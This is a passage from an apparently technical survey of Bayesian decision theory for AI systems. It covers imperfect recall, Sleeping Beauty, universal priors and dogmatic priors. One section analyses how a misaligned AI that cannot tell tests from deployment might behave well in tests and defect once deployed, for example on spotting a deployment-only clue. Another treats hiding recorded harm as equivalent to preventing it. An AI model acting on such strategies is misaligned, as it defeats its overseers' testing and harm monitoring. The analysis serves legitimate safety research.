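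For example, suppose a valve can be sound, have a hairline crack, or be fully cracked. Running the pump is worth +10, −5 and −16 in those three conditions, and stopping it is worth 0. The true shares of the conditions are 50%, 30% and 20%, but the controller's prior gives each one 1/3.

| What the controller learns | Credence in sound | Credence in hairline crack | Credence in full crack | Value of running |
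|---|---|---|---|---|
| nothing | 0.333 | 0.333 | 0.333 | −3.67 |
| 20% are fully cracked | 0.40 | 0.40 | 0.20 | −1.20 |
| 30% have a hairline crack | 0.35 | 0.30 | 0.35 | −3.60 |
| 50% are sound | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.25 | −0.25 |
| all three shares | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.20 | +0.30 |

Running is the right decision, but the controller stops after learning any one of the three shares.

Gyenis and colleagues prove that an inaccessible decision exists for some choice of utilities exactly when p* lies in the Bayes Blind Spot of p. The Blind Spot is the set of measures that the agent cannot reach from p by learning the probabilities of the cells of such a partition. A measure p* is in this set exactly when no two states ω have the same ratio p*(ω)/p(ω), as in the example, where the ratios are 1.5, 0.9 and 0.6. If the true shares were 50%, 25% and 25%, two of the ratios would be equal, and learning that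 50% of valves are sound would give the controller the correct measure.

The proof constructs suitable utilities from the logarithm of the ratio, g = log(p*/p). For each partition, let q be the agent's new measure. The expected value of g under p* exceeds its expected value under q by

Σ p*(B) × [D(p*_B‖p_B) + D(p_B‖p*_B)],

where the sum runs over the cells B, and p_B and p*_B are the two measures conditional on B. Relative entropy is never negative. In a cell with two or more states, different ratios make p_B and p*_B differ, so the sum is strictly positive. A finite space has only finitely many partitions, so there is a gap between the expected value of g under p* and the highest value it reaches under any q. Subtracting a constant that lies in this gap gives an act whose expected utility is positive under p* and negative for the agent whatever it learns.

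With at least three states, almost every p* lies in the Blind Spot, meaning that the exceptions have volume 0 in the space of all measures. For each p* in the Blind Spot, uncountably many pairs of utility functions make the right decision inaccessible. Gyenis and colleagues conclude that the phenomenon is not rare.

They also prove that an agent would get any inaccessible decision wrong from its prior alone. They take this to mean that an informed decision cannot be worse than a less informed one, but that can be false for a single piece of information. Keep the same prior and true shares, but let running be worth +20, +10 and −29. By its prior, the controller values running at +0.33 and correctly runs the pump. If it learns that 30% of valves have a hairline crack, its estimate falls to −0.15 and it stops the pump, although the true value of running is +7.2. This is consistent with Good's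 theorem, which averages over everything the agent might learn, using the agent's own prior.

The proof chooses the utilities to fit p and p*, so it does not show that a typical decision is inaccessible. The gap it relies on can be small. In the table, the controller loses only 0.3 per decision by making the mistake. The result also depends on excluding complete information. A controller that learned the shares of both full cracks and hairline cracks could work out the share of sound valves and would run the pump. In the original pump problem, where valves are only "cracked" or "sound", learning one share reveals the other, so inaccessible decisions cannot arise. The theorem assumes that the agent has no credences about p* itself, so it does not cover a controller with a prior over the possible shares, which could treat each reported share as evidence about the others.

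## Evidence that does not settle where the system is or whether its record is true

A system can conditionalize only on a set of histories, and some of what it learns can't be expressed as one. Suppose the plant's software calls the pump controller twice in one day and clears its memory between the calls. "This is the second call today" is false during the first call and true during the second, but both calls belong to the same history, so no set of histories corresponds to the statement. The same is true of "I am now being asked this". The closest event is "the program receives this question at some point", which doesn't distinguish the two calls.

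A centred world is a pair (ω, k), where ω is a history and k is a position in it, such as the first or second call. A self-locating credence is a credence in a set of centred worlds. The measure P does not determine such credences, because it does not specify how to divide a history's probability among its positions or whether a history with more positions should count for more.

An agent has imperfect recall if it loses information. *The Computational Complexity of Single-Player Imperfect-Recall Games* (Tewolde, Oesterheld and colleagues, 2023) gives several reasons why AI systems may have it although computer memory is cheap. A driving assistant that takes over after a human error may have to judge how good the driver is without being allowed to store that judgment. A system may run on many machines that cannot share information in time, or users may start many copies of it. Someone may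 also test whether a system is trustworthy in a simulation before using it in the real world. In poker, forgetting saves computation. According to *Imperfect-Recall Games* (2024), simplified versions of the game in which the player forgets unimportant details were a key component of the first superhuman programs for no-limit Texas hold'em.

### Sleeping Beauty

In the Sleeping Beauty problem, which the philosopher Adam Elga made well known in 2000, experimenters put Beauty to sleep on Sunday and toss a fair coin. If it lands heads, they wake her on Monday only. If it lands tails, they wake her on Monday, erase her memory of that day, and wake her again on Tuesday. When she wakes, what should her credence in heads be?

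Let n(ω) be the number of positions in ω at which the agent has its present evidence. The two usual answers come from different rules:

- Halfing conditions P on the event that the evidence occurs at least once, then divides each history's probability evenly among its n(ω) positions.
- Thirding gives each position with that evidence the weight P(ω), then scales the weights so that they sum to 1.

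| Rule | Heads, Monday | Tails, Monday | Tails, Tuesday |
|---|---|---|---|
| Halfing | 1/2 | 1/4 | 1/4 |
| Thirding | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 |

If no history contains the evidence more than once, both rules reduce to conditionalization.

The case for 1/2 is that Beauty knew on Sunday that she would wake up in this condition, so she learns nothing about the coin by waking. The case for 1/3 is that if the experimenters repeated the procedure many times, a third of her awakenings would follow heads. Both answers have awkward consequences. For example, a thirder knows on Sunday that her credence in heads will fall from 1/2 to 1/3, whatever happens. Such a predictable change would be a mistake if her evidence formed a partition, but the awakenings do not partition the histories, because the tails history contains two awakenings.

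The halfer faces a difficulty when the experimenters tell her that it is Monday. If she conditions the credences in the table on this information, her credence in heads rises to 2/3. The philosopher David Lewis accepted this result, even though the experimenters could wait until Monday night to toss the coin. A "double halfer" applies the halfing rule again and stays at 1/2, but then she does not update her credences in centred worlds by conditionalization.

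Bets seem to favor thirding. *On the Interpretation of Decision Problems with Imperfect Recall* (Piccione and Rubinstein, 1997) considers an agreement, offered at every awakening, that pays 1.1 on heads, when there is one awakening, and costs 1 on tails, when there are two. A halfer values it at 0.5 × 1.1 − 0.5 × 1 = 0.05 and accepts. But on tails she accepts twice and loses 2, so she loses 0.45 on average. If she also takes a fair bet on Sunday that wins 1.5 on tails and loses 1.5 on heads, she is certain to lose overall, by 0.4 on heads and 0.5 on tails. A thirder values the agreement at −0.3 and refuses it.

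The halfer can also refuse the agreement if she treats her present choice as evidence of what she does at the other awakening, as evidential decision theory recommends. Tails then costs 2, and she values the agreement at −0.45. But Conitzer (2015), in *A Dutch book against sleeping beauties who are evidential decision theorists*, describes a variant in which such an agent loses for certain, whether she is a halfer or a thirder. He assumes that her choice is also evidence about what she would do with different but symmetric information. *Can rational choice guide us to correct de se beliefs?* urges caution about all such arguments, because an agent's strange action may have a cause other than her beliefs. It also shows that a thirder maximizes her expected total in additive games, where the payoffs from separate decisions add up.

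In an additive version of the pump example, gains and losses are summed across calls. Suppose the prior probability of a cracked valve is 0.06 and there is no sensor. If the valve is sound, the plant calls the controller once a day, and running gains 10. If it is cracked, a leak forces a restart, so the plant calls the controller twice. The controller does not remember the first call during the second, and each decision to run loses 100. The policy of running is worth 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 200 = −2.6 a day. A thirder's credence in a crack during a call is 0.12/1.06 = 0.113, above the stopping threshold of 0.091, so it stops. A halfer that considers only the effects of the present call keeps its credence at 0.06, values running at 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4, and runs.

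### The absent-minded driver

In Piccione and Rubinstein's best-known example, unlike in Sleeping Beauty, the agent's choices affect how many times he faces the decision. A driver must leave a highway at the second exit to get home, which is worth 4. The first exit leads to a disastrous area, worth 0, and driving past both exits leads to a motel, worth 1. The junctions look the same, and at each one the driver cannot remember whether he has already passed another.

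Before he sets out, he can plan to continue at every junction with some probability p, using a fresh random draw each time. The plan's value is

4 × p(1 − p) + 1 × p² = 4p − 3p².

The expected payoff is highest at p = 2/3, where it equals 4/3. Always continuing takes the driver past his exit and is worth 1, while always exiting takes him off the road too early and is worth 0. He therefore needs to randomize, which an agent with perfect recall never needs to do.

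At a junction, he may want to reconsider. Let α be his credence that it is the first. If he can adopt a new p for the rest of the journey, its expected value is

α(4p − 3p²) + (1 − α)(4 − 3p),

which is highest at p = (7α − 3)/(6α), or at 0 if that is negative. Under the original plan he always reaches the first junction and reaches the second with probability 2/3, so thirding gives α = 1/(1 + 2/3) = 3/5. The best p is then 1/3. He has learned nothing that he did not expect and wants the same things as before, yet he now prefers to exit twice as often as he planned.

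After switching to 1/3, the driver would want to switch again. If he continues with probability 1/3, he should have α = 3/4, which makes 1/2 the best p. The only p he would not want to revise is 4/9, which has an expected payoff of 32/27, or about 1.19. He would therefore do worse with this plan than with the original one.

The calculation is flawed because it varies p while holding α fixed at 3/5, although α depends on p. Piccione and Rubinstein point out that in Savage's theory, a state of the world must not depend on the act. "I am at the second junction" is not such a state, because its probability depends on what the driver does at the first.

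### Restoring agreement with the plan

Under Piccione and Rubinstein's modified multiself approach, the driver at a junction should choose only what to do there, taking his behavior at the other junction as given. Suppose he expects to continue with probability 2/3 at the other junction and assigns probability α = 3/5 to being at the first. Exiting now is worth 0.6 × 0 + 0.4 × 4 = 1.6. Continuing is worth 0.6 × (1/3 × 4 + 2/3 × 1) + 0.4 × 1 = 1.6. The values are equal, so he has no reason to depart from the plan. Piccione and Rubinstein prove that every optimal plan passes this test. The approach in effect combines thirding with causal decision theory, which counts only what an act brings about.

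Under halfing, the driver would abandon the plan. His α would be 2/3, because he gives the one-junction history its full probability of 1/3 and divides the remaining 2/3 equally between two junctions. Exiting would then be worth 1.33 and continuing 1.67. Halfing agrees with the plan if he instead uses evidential decision theory and assumes that whatever p he adopts now, he adopts at both junctions. Halfing gives each complete journey the probability it had before he set out, so he again maximizes 4p − 3p².

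An optimal plan passes the multiself test, but inferior plans can pass too. Suppose that running the pump with a crack costs 100 once, whether the controller runs it at one or both of the day's two calls. With the prior of 0.06, always running is worth 0.94 × 10 − 0.06 × 100 = 3.4 a day. But if the controller expects to stop at every other call, running at this one is worth 0.887 × 10 − 0.113 × 100 = −2.45, so it stays stopped and earns 0. The controller has no reason to change its decision at one call alone, although running at both would be worth 3.4 a day.

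Another proposal makes the choice without using self-locating credences. The driver picks a whole policy by its expected utility over complete histories and then follows it. Each p gives the three journeys probabilities of 1 − p, p(1 − p) and p². These form an ordinary probability measure that does not involve α. Supporters call this kind of choice updateless. Piccione and Rubinstein, who have no firm view on the paradox, accept that a driver who can commit in advance should choose the best plan. Halpern and Pass, in *Sequential Equilibrium in Games of Imperfect Recall*, likewise define equilibrium for players who choose their strategies before the game and cannot change them afterwards.

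Choosing whole policies does not tell the driver how confident to be that he is at the first junction, which a passenger might reasonably ask. It can also leave no stable outcome when agents compete. Suppose two copies of a program each pick one of two rooms without communicating. They gain 5 if they meet, but lose 1 of that if a rival, who wants to be where they meet, picks the same room. The program's best policy is to send both copies to the room the rival is less likely to pick, but the rival then does better by moving there. Randomizing doesn't help the program, because the copies would often miss each other. No pair of policies, one for the program and one for the rival, is therefore stable. If each copy instead considers only its own move, it is stable for both copies and the rival to pick the same room.

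The best policy can also be hard to find. Tewolde and colleagues show that a policy's value is a polynomial in the probabilities of its actions, as 4p − 3p² is for the driver. An algorithm can find the best policy in time polynomial in the size of the decision tree if the agent has perfect recall. The problem is NP-hard with imperfect recall, even if all the decisions look the same to the agent and the tree has a depth of only three, so no algorithm is likely to solve every large case efficiently. The policies that pass the causal test with thirding are exactly the polynomial's Karush–Kuhn–Tucker points, where no small change to the policy gives a first-order improvement. A designer can look for these points with gradient methods. Self-locating credences thus help in the search for a good policy, even if the policy's value is calculated without them.

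The same method applies when someone predicts the agent by running a copy of it. *Can CDT rationalise the ex ante optimal policy via modified anthropics?* (Cooper, Oesterheld and Conitzer, 2024) discusses Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take a closed box alone or together with an open box containing $1,000. A predictor has put $1,000,000 in the closed box if it predicted that the agent would take only that box. Suppose the predictor tosses a coin. On heads, it fills the closed box at random, and on tails, it simulates the agent and fills the box according to the result. The agent's credence that it is in the simulation should be 1/4 under halfing and 1/3 under thirding. Taking only the closed box gains $1,000,000 if the agent is in the simulation and costs $1,000 if it is not, so with a credence of 1/3, this choice has the higher causal expected value. It is also the better policy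 in advance, with an expected value of $750,000, compared with $251,000 for taking both boxes.

Cooper and colleagues extend this to cases without a literal simulation. If the rest of the world depends differentiably on the agent's policy, they can define self-locating credences under which the best policy passes the causal test. For some discontinuous forms of dependence, no reasonable credences make this true in every case.

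### Hiding the difference between a test and the real task

A designer can make use of a system's uncertainty about its position. Chen, Ghersengorin and Petersen (2024), in *Imperfect Recall and AI Delegation*, model a principal who must decide whether to deploy an AI that may be misaligned. The principal can test the AI first but cannot punish it or restrict its options. A misaligned AI that recognizes the tests will behave well in all of them and pursue its own goals once deployed, so the principal learns nothing from the tests.

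In the model, the AI chooses between a good and a bad action in each of N tests, and chooses once more if the principal deploys it. It forgets everything between choices and cannot tell a test from deployment. In deployment, the good action gives the principal G and a misaligned AI −1, while the bad action gives the principal −1 and a misaligned AI R. If the principal does not deploy the AI, both get 0. An aligned AI has the same payoffs as the principal and always chooses the good action.

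Suppose the principal deploys the AI only if it acts well in every test. A misaligned AI that chooses the good action with probability γ has an expected payoff of

γᴺ × [R(1 − γ) − γ].

If γ is 0, it never passes, and if γ is 1, it passes but then does what it dislikes. Its best choice is γ = N/(N + 1) × R/(R + 1). For R = 1, this gives the following probabilities.

| Tests | Good action on each occasion | Passing every test |
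|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.375 | 0.053 |
| 10 | 0.455 | 0.0004 |

More tests make the misaligned AI behave better on each occasion, but they also give it more chances to fail, and the second effect is stronger. As the number of tests N grows, the principal becomes almost certain to detect the AI.

If R is greater than 1/G, the principal can do better by deploying even a misaligned AI. With R = 4 and G = 1, a principal with many tests can commit to deploying any AI that acts well in slightly less than 80% of them. The misaligned AI then acts well about 80% of the time, in deployment as well as in tests, and the principal gets about 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6 from it. Unlike detection, this requires a binding commitment, because a principal free to decide later would deploy such an AI whatever the tests showed, and an AI that expected this would always act badly.

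The principal could also choose the number of tests at random and let the AI remember everything. Chen and colleagues prove that this works equally well if she can commit to the randomization. If she cannot, the tests are useless. After the largest possible number of tests, the AI would know that the next task was real and would choose the bad action. The principal would therefore have no reason to trust an AI merely because it had got that far.

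Although the AI may notice clues about its position, detection still becomes almost certain with enough tests, provided that the probability of each possible clue in a test stays above some fixed positive number. This condition is demanding. It fails if some clue appears only in deployment, and a misaligned AI could then act well until it saw that clue. The model also assumes that the AI keeps to a plan that was optimal in advance, which it will do only if it combines credences and choices in one of the ways that avoid the driver's inconsistency.

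### Harm that occurs and harm that is recorded

A system can know exactly where it is in its history and still have a false record of that history. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) studies systems that learn about harm from data and block actions that are too likely to cause it. The paper compares two theories about the data entry that marks harm. The entry is 1 when harm has occurred under the "occurred" theory, and when the recording process registers harm under the "recorded" theory. The theories otherwise make the same predictions.

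Let z₁ … zₜ be the observations up to step t, including these entries. By Bayes' rule,

P(occurred | z₁ … zₜ) / P(recorded | z₁ … zₜ) = [P(occurred) / P(recorded)] × the product over k of [P_occ(zₖ | z₁ … zₖ₋₁) / P_rec(zₖ | z₁ … zₖ₋₁)].

While the recorder works, both theories give each observation the same probability, so the ratio of their posteriors stays equal to the ratio of their priors, however much data the system collects. If the recorder fails, the entries follow "recorded", because they are by definition what the recorder produces. However long the recorder worked before failing, the logarithm of the posterior ratio of the true theory of harm to "recorded" then falls on average by the relative entropy D(P_rec‖P_occ) at each step, which is positive whenever the predictions differ.

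Suppose the pump's damage gauge supplies the entries, and the controller starts with a credence of 0.6 in "occurred" and 0.4 in "recorded". After a million correct entries, these credences are unchanged. Then the gauge visibly jams at "no damage" while other signs make damage 95% probable. The entry "no damage" has probability 0.05 under "occurred" and 1 under "recorded", so the controller's credence in "occurred" drops to 0.03/0.43, or about 0.07.

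The controller must now decide whether to run the pump, knowing that the valve is cracked and the gauge is still jammed. Suppose its designer valued a run at −100 if it results in damage, in whatever sense the entry uses, and +10 otherwise. Running is worth −100 if the entry means "occurred" and +10 if it means "recorded", because the gauge will register nothing. The expected value of running would have been −56 before the incident and is now about +2.3, so the controller runs the pump. It has conditioned correctly on true evidence about what the gauge displayed, but it still acts as if unrecorded damage did not matter.

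Any rule that learns what harm is from sensor data alone has this weakness. Unlike the two pump models with swapped labels, these theories eventually make different predictions, but the data that separate them favor the wrong one. Under the "recorded" theory, hiding harm is as good as preventing it, which is the self-delusion problem again. A second gauge would expose the failure of the first, but the system could then adopt the theory that harm is whatever the two gauges register together.

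Bengio and colleagues propose a partial remedy: consult every theory whose posterior is not too small compared with those of the more probable theories, and use the highest probability of harm that any of them gives. As the threshold for inclusion is lowered, the probability that this set contains both "occurred" and "recorded" at every step before the recorder first fails approaches 1. If interference with the recorder itself counts as harm under "occurred", the system could then avoid the first instance of tampering. The remedy does not protect against a recorder that breaks by accident, after which "occurred" may drop out of the set.

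A designer could also include theories in which harm is a hidden state and the entry is a fallible sign of it, as the alarm is of a crack. A jammed gauge would not refute such a theory, because the theory allows for false entries. But the entries cannot show that the theory's hidden state is harm rather than something that usually accompanies harm.

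## The prior: what must have weight before any evidence

If a system's prior assigns probability 0 to a hypothesis A about harm, no amount of evidence can raise that probability. When P(A) = 0, P(A and E) = 0 for every event E, so P(A | E) = 0 whenever it is defined. A controller that starts with credence 0 in a crack will attribute even a thousand consecutive alarms to sensor error. *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* (2016), Jan Leike's doctoral thesis, describes a hypothesis with prior 0 as refuted from the beginning.

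### Positive credence in every possibility

Regularity requires every event except the empty one to have positive credence. Lewis, in *A Subjectivist's Guide to Objective Chance*, makes it a condition of reasonableness. Someone who violated it and learned by conditionalizing would refuse to believe some propositions no matter how strong the evidence for them.

A controller with eight possible histories can satisfy regularity by giving each one positive probability, but this is impossible when the histories are endless sequences of readings. At most n non-overlapping events can each have probability 1/n or more, because the probabilities of n + 1 such events would sum to more than 1. Every positive probability is at least 1/n for some n, so only countably many non-overlapping events can have positive probability. Since there are uncountably many endless sequences of readings, all but countably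 many of them must have probability 0.

Lewis avoids this conclusion by allowing infinitesimal credences, which are greater than 0 but smaller than every positive real number. The philosopher Timothy Williamson objected in 2007 that even infinitesimals are too large. Let p be the probability that a fair coin lands heads on every toss forever. The tosses after the first form the same kind of sequence, so the probability that they all land heads should also be p. The first toss lands heads with probability 1/2, so p = p/2, and therefore p = 0. Defenders of infinitesimals reply that the two events are different sets of histories and need not have the same probability.

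Infinitesimal priors are also of little help to a system with finite data. Conditioning multiplies a theory's prior by P(data | theory)/P(data), which is at most 1/P(data). If the data had an ordinary positive probability, this factor is finite, so an infinitesimal credence stays infinitesimal.

Belot (2023), in *Unprincipled*, asks only that the prior give positive probability to every body of evidence the agent might acquire. If the evidence is a sequence of readings, this means every possible finite initial segment. Conditioning is then always defined, but the agent may still learn nothing. For example, a controller that treats each reading as a fair coin toss gives every sequence of n readings probability 1/2ⁿ. After a million "ok" readings, it still assigns probability 1/2 to an alarm on the next reading and 0 to no alarm ever sounding.

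A designer who wants the system to learn can instead list countably many theories and give each a positive weight. If the true theory is on the list, the system can then learn it.

### What a positive weight guarantees

Let the theories be P₁, P₂, …, with positive weights w₁, w₂, … that sum to 1. Their mixture gives a sequence of readings x the probability

ξ(x) = w₁P₁(x) + w₂P₂(x) + …

The mixture ξ(x) = Σᵢ wᵢPᵢ(x) has no negative terms, so ξ(x) ≥ wᵢPᵢ(x) for every theory i and every x, a property called dominance. Conditioning the mixture on x changes the weight of theory i from wᵢ to wᵢPᵢ(x)/ξ(x).

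Suppose the true theory P has weight w. We can score a predictor by its logarithmic loss, which is −ln of the probability it gave to what happened. Over any sequence x, the mixture's total loss exceeds the true theory's by

ln P(x) − ln ξ(x) ≤ ln(1/w).

The bound doesn't depend on the length of the sequence. Averaging the left side over the true probabilities gives the relative entropy of P from ξ, so this relative entropy also never exceeds ln(1/w).

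For example, suppose the controller's mixture gives weight 1/1000 to the theory that a timing fault makes the sensor raise an alarm on every seventh reading and report "ok" otherwise. If the theory is true, the extra loss is never more than ln 1000 ≈ 6.9. The number of wrong predictions is also limited if the controller always predicts the reading that the mixture makes more probable. Whenever it is wrong, the mixture gave the actual reading a probability of at most 1/2, so the mixture's probability for the whole sequence at least halves. By dominance, that probability can never fall below 1/1000. Ten wrong predictions would reduce it to 1/1024 or less, so the controller makes at most nine.

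If the truth is probabilistic, even a predictor that knows the true probabilities makes mistakes, so we compare probabilities instead of counting mistakes. By Pinsker's inequality, the squared difference between the mixture's probability of an alarm and the true one is at most half the relative entropy for that reading. If the truth has prior weight 1/1000, the expected sum of these squares is at most about 3.45, which limits how often the two probabilities can differ by more than 0.1.

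| Weight of the truth | Limit on extra logarithmic loss | Most wrong predictions, if the truth is deterministic | Limit on the expected number of readings with a difference above 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/10 | 2.3 | 3 | 115 |
| 1/1000 | 6.9 | 9 | 345 |
| 1/2¹⁰⁰ | 69.3 | 100 | 3,466 |

These limits cover an endless future and are often far from tight. Leike's thesis proves that if the true probabilities for a two-valued reading always stay at least ε away from 1/2, the expected number of extra wrong predictions is at most ln(1/w)/ε. For a valve known to be sound, "ok" has probability 0.9, so ε is 0.4, and with a weight w of 1/1000 the expected number of extra wrong predictions is at most about 17.

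The limits don't restrict when the mistakes come or how much damage they do. A false theory can agree with the truth for years before it fails, and a single wrong prediction may be enough to wreck the pump. The weight of the true theory also need not approach 1, since theories that make the same predictions keep their relative weights. But its weight is unlikely to fall far below its starting value. Under P, the ratio ξ(x)/P(x) has an expected value of at most 1 at every step, and by Ville's inequality, the probability that the ratio ever reaches 100 is at most 1/100. So the probability that the true theory's weight ever falls to a hundredth of its starting value is also at most 1/100.

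### Merging of opinions

A controller may need to predict more than the next reading, such as whether an alarm will ever sound again. A theorem that David Blackwell and Lester Dubins proved in 1962 covers such events. Let P be the true measure and Q the controller's. P is absolutely continuous with respect to Q if every event with probability 0 under Q also has probability 0 under P. In that case, with P-probability 1,

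the largest value of |P(A | x₁ … xₙ) − Q(A | x₁ … xₙ)| over all events A

approaches 0 as n grows. Leike's thesis applies this to the hypothesis that all ravens are black. No finite number of ravens can prove it, but if it is true with probability 1, an agent whose prior meets the condition becomes as confident of it as we like.

A mixture Q that gives the true distribution P a weight w > 0 meets the condition, because Q(A) ≥ wP(A) for every event A. The theorem also applies to two observers with different priors. If their priors give probability 0 to the same events, each is certain that their opinions will merge as they see the same data. The theorem gives no bound on how long this takes.

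Weaker conditions on the prior still allow weaker forms of learning. Suppose the readings are independent, with an unknown alarm rate, and the controller's prior spreads credence evenly over all rates from 0 to 1. After k alarms in n readings, the controller assigns the next alarm probability (k + 1)/(n + 2), which is Laplace's rule. If the true rate is 0.1, this probability approaches 0.1. But the event "the long-run share of alarms is exactly 0.1" then has true probability 1, while the controller's credence in it is 0 and remains 0. Absolute continuity therefore fails, and so does merging. The controller's predictions are still only slightly worse than if it knew the true rate. Its extra logarithmic loss over n readings is at most ln(n + 1), which is about 6.9 for a thousand readings and grows slowly without limit.

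### The Solomonoff prior

The choice of theories and weights remains. In 1964 Ray Solomonoff proposed, in effect, to include every theory that a program can compute and to give more weight to those with shorter programs. Let U be a universal machine, a computer that can imitate any other if we put suitable instructions before the program. The Solomonoff prior of a sequence x is

M(x) = the sum of 2^(−length of p) over the programs p that make U print x first.

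M is the semimeasure that results from feeding U random bits, and no program can compute it exactly.

M dominates every computable theory, and a theory whose shortest description takes K bits has a weight of about 1/2ᴷ. If the data follow a deterministic rule with a 100-bit description, a system that predicts with M will therefore make at most about 100 wrong predictions.

However, no predictor can learn every sequence. Given any predictor, we can define a sequence in which each symbol is the one to which the predictor assigns a lower probability. If a program can compute the predictor, a program can also print this sequence, so no computable predictor learns every computable sequence. The Solomonoff prior avoids this limit only because it isn't computable.

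The weights also depend on the machine. Sunehag and Hutter use the example of a box that holds an apple, an orange or a carrot to show how the choice of code determines the prior. A code that first separates vegetables from fruit, and then one fruit from the other, gives the carrot a probability of 1/2 and the apple and the orange 1/4 each. A code with one letter per object gives each of them 1/3.

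The choice of machine has a limited effect on prediction. If a second machine can run the first one's programs with c extra bits of instructions, switching to the second lowers no theory's weight by more than a factor of 2ᶜ, up to a constant, and adds at most about c mistakes. But c can be any size. In *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality*, Leike and Hutter (2015) point out that on a machine with no program shorter than m bits, nothing guarantees fewer than m mistakes.

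### Universal priors that stop an agent from learning

Hutter presented AIXI in 2000 as a theory without parameters. In 2015, he and Leike showed that its behavior can depend almost entirely on the universal Turing machine used to define its prior. The bounds on prediction error apply to the percepts the agent receives, and it receives only those that follow its own actions.

Their main construction is the dogmatic prior. Let π be any computable policy and ξ any universal mixture, with rewards between 0 and 1. Define an environment ν that behaves exactly like ξ as long as the agent follows π, but gives a reward of 0 forever after the first departure. The new prior is

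ξ′ = ½ν + (ε/2)ξ.

This prior is still universal, because every theory in ξ keeps a positive weight. While the agent follows π, both parts give every percept the same probability, so their weights stay in the ratio 1 : ε. The agent values departing from π at no more than ε/(1 + ε), which is less than ε. It therefore never departs from π as long as it values following π at more than ε.

Suppose π is "never start the pump". On a scale from 0 to 1, leaving the pump idle is worth 0.02 and running it is really worth 0.9. With ε = 0.01, the controller's credence in ν starts at 0.990 and stays there. It values starting the pump at no more than 0.0099, which is less than 0.02, so it leaves the pump idle. The controller may predict everything about an idle pump correctly, and only starting the pump would reveal its mistake.

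A dogmatic prior can also make AIXI worse than chance. If the task is to predict bits and π gets only every third bit right, AIXI copies π and scores 1/3, while random guessing scores 1/2. Leike and Hutter note that, with arbitrary weights, any mixture of environments that react to the agent's actions can have the same problem.

They also construct an indifference prior for an agent that has two actions and a fixed lifetime of m steps. The machine reads the first m bits of each program as a key that specifies the steps at which to swap the two actions before the rest of the program receives them. All keys have the same weight, so both actions are equally likely to have any given effect. Every policy then has the same expected reward over the agent's lifetime, so the agent's behavior depends entirely on how it breaks ties.

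There is no accepted definition of a natural machine that a designer could use to exclude such machines, although Leike and Hutter agree that they are unnatural. In 2010, Markus Müller tried to derive weights for machines from how easily they simulate one another, and found that no stable set of weights exists. A designer could instead allow only machines that can run a reference machine's programs, and have their own programs run on it, with a few extra bits. The designer would still have to choose the reference machine, and the limit can still admit dogmatic machines. With ε = 0.01, the dogmatic machine needs only seven extra bits to run the reference machine's programs. The extra bits needed in the other direction include a description of π, which is short for a policy such as "never start the pump".

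A more constructive reply is to make the agent explore. Tor Lattimore's BayesExp, which adds bursts of exploration to a Bayesian agent, approaches the best possible value on average over time, whatever the machine. But it must sometimes take actions that it considers very likely to be extremely damaging or dangerous. In the pump example, it might run the pump with a valve that is almost certainly cracked. The standard BayesExp meets is also weak, because an agent can meet it by falling into a trap, where the best remaining policy is easy to learn but earns little.

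Exploration is safer where every mistake can be undone. In Markov decision processes where the agent can always return to any state, a Bayesian agent whose planning horizon keeps growing learns to act optimally. In prediction tasks, a horizon of a single step also removes the problem, because predicted penalties in the distant future then have no effect. Whether dogmatism is harmful depends on the policy π, since the same construction would hold a controller to a policy that engineers had tested and wanted it to keep.

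### Agents that model one another

Choosing a prior is harder when the environment contains other agents with priors of their own. In 1993 Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer studied players in an infinitely repeated game who each maximize expected utility. They showed that if each player's prior contains a "grain of truth", meaning it gives positive probability to the strategies the others actually use, play eventually comes close to a Nash equilibrium, so that no player can gain more than a small amount by changing strategy alone.

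It is hard to find a class of policies that is large enough to be interesting and also contains the best policies for agents who are uncertain over that class. An agent is usually harder to compute than the policies it considers. For example, AIXI considers only computable environments but is not computable itself, so it gives no weight to an environment that contains a second AIXI.

*A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) describes a small class of policies for the repeated prisoner's dilemma that includes the best policy against an unknown member of the class. In each round, each player gains by defecting, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Each policy in the class cooperates until a set round, or until the other player defects, and defects from then on. An agent that doesn't know when the other player plans to defect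 does best to cooperate until that defection seems close enough, then defect, and this policy is also in the class. If the class also includes "tit for tat", which copies the other player's last move, the best policy falls outside it.

Their general solution uses a reflective oracle, an imagined device that answers questions about programs, including programs that consult the oracle. A question consists of a program, an input and a number p. The oracle answers "yes" if the program outputs 1 with probability above p and "no" if it outputs 0 with probability above 1 − p. Otherwise it may answer at random. Consider a program that queries the oracle about whether it will itself output 1 with probability above 1/2, then outputs 0 if the answer is "yes" and 1 if the answer is "no". Either definite answer would be false. But if the oracle gives each answer half the time, the program outputs 1 with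 probability exactly 1/2, so the oracle is allowed to answer at random.

Programs with this oracle can compute a class of policies that includes every ordinary computable policy. The class also contains the best policies for agents uncertain over the class, because such an agent can ask the oracle which of two actions has the higher expected value. If the values are equal, the oracle's random answer selects the action. No program can compute the oracle exactly, but one can produce guesses that converge to it, without indicating how close they are.

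A grain of truth still doesn't ensure good play if the agents don't know the game. In matching pennies, one player wins when the two coins match and the other when they differ. Leike and colleagues show that dogmatic priors can make the first player repeat heads, heads, tails while the second always plays heads. The second player then wins a third of the rounds forever, although it could win every round by playing the opposite of the pattern. Thompson sampling fixes this by having each agent draw a theory at random from its posterior, act as if it were true for a while, and then draw again. The random draws produce enough exploration that, for any small margin, the probability that each agent's policy is within that margin of its best response approaches 1.

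Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, including Leike and Taylor, return to the problem in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (2025). They report that the 2016 paper did not fully formulate or prove a solution to Kalai and Lehrer's own problem, since it relied on Thompson sampling instead of Bayes-optimal play. They give a proof for known repeated games. *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* extends the construction to agents whose theories describe whole universes, including the agent's own behavior.

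### When the truth is missing

Leaving the true hypothesis out of the prior does little harm if the prior gives weight to hypotheses close to it. Suppose the alarm rate is a number that no program can compute. The Solomonoff prior gives credence 0 to the event that alarms have this long-run rate, but it includes computable rates arbitrarily close to the true one. Leike's thesis shows that the prior's predictions for the next reading then differ noticeably from the true probabilities in a fraction of steps that tends to zero.

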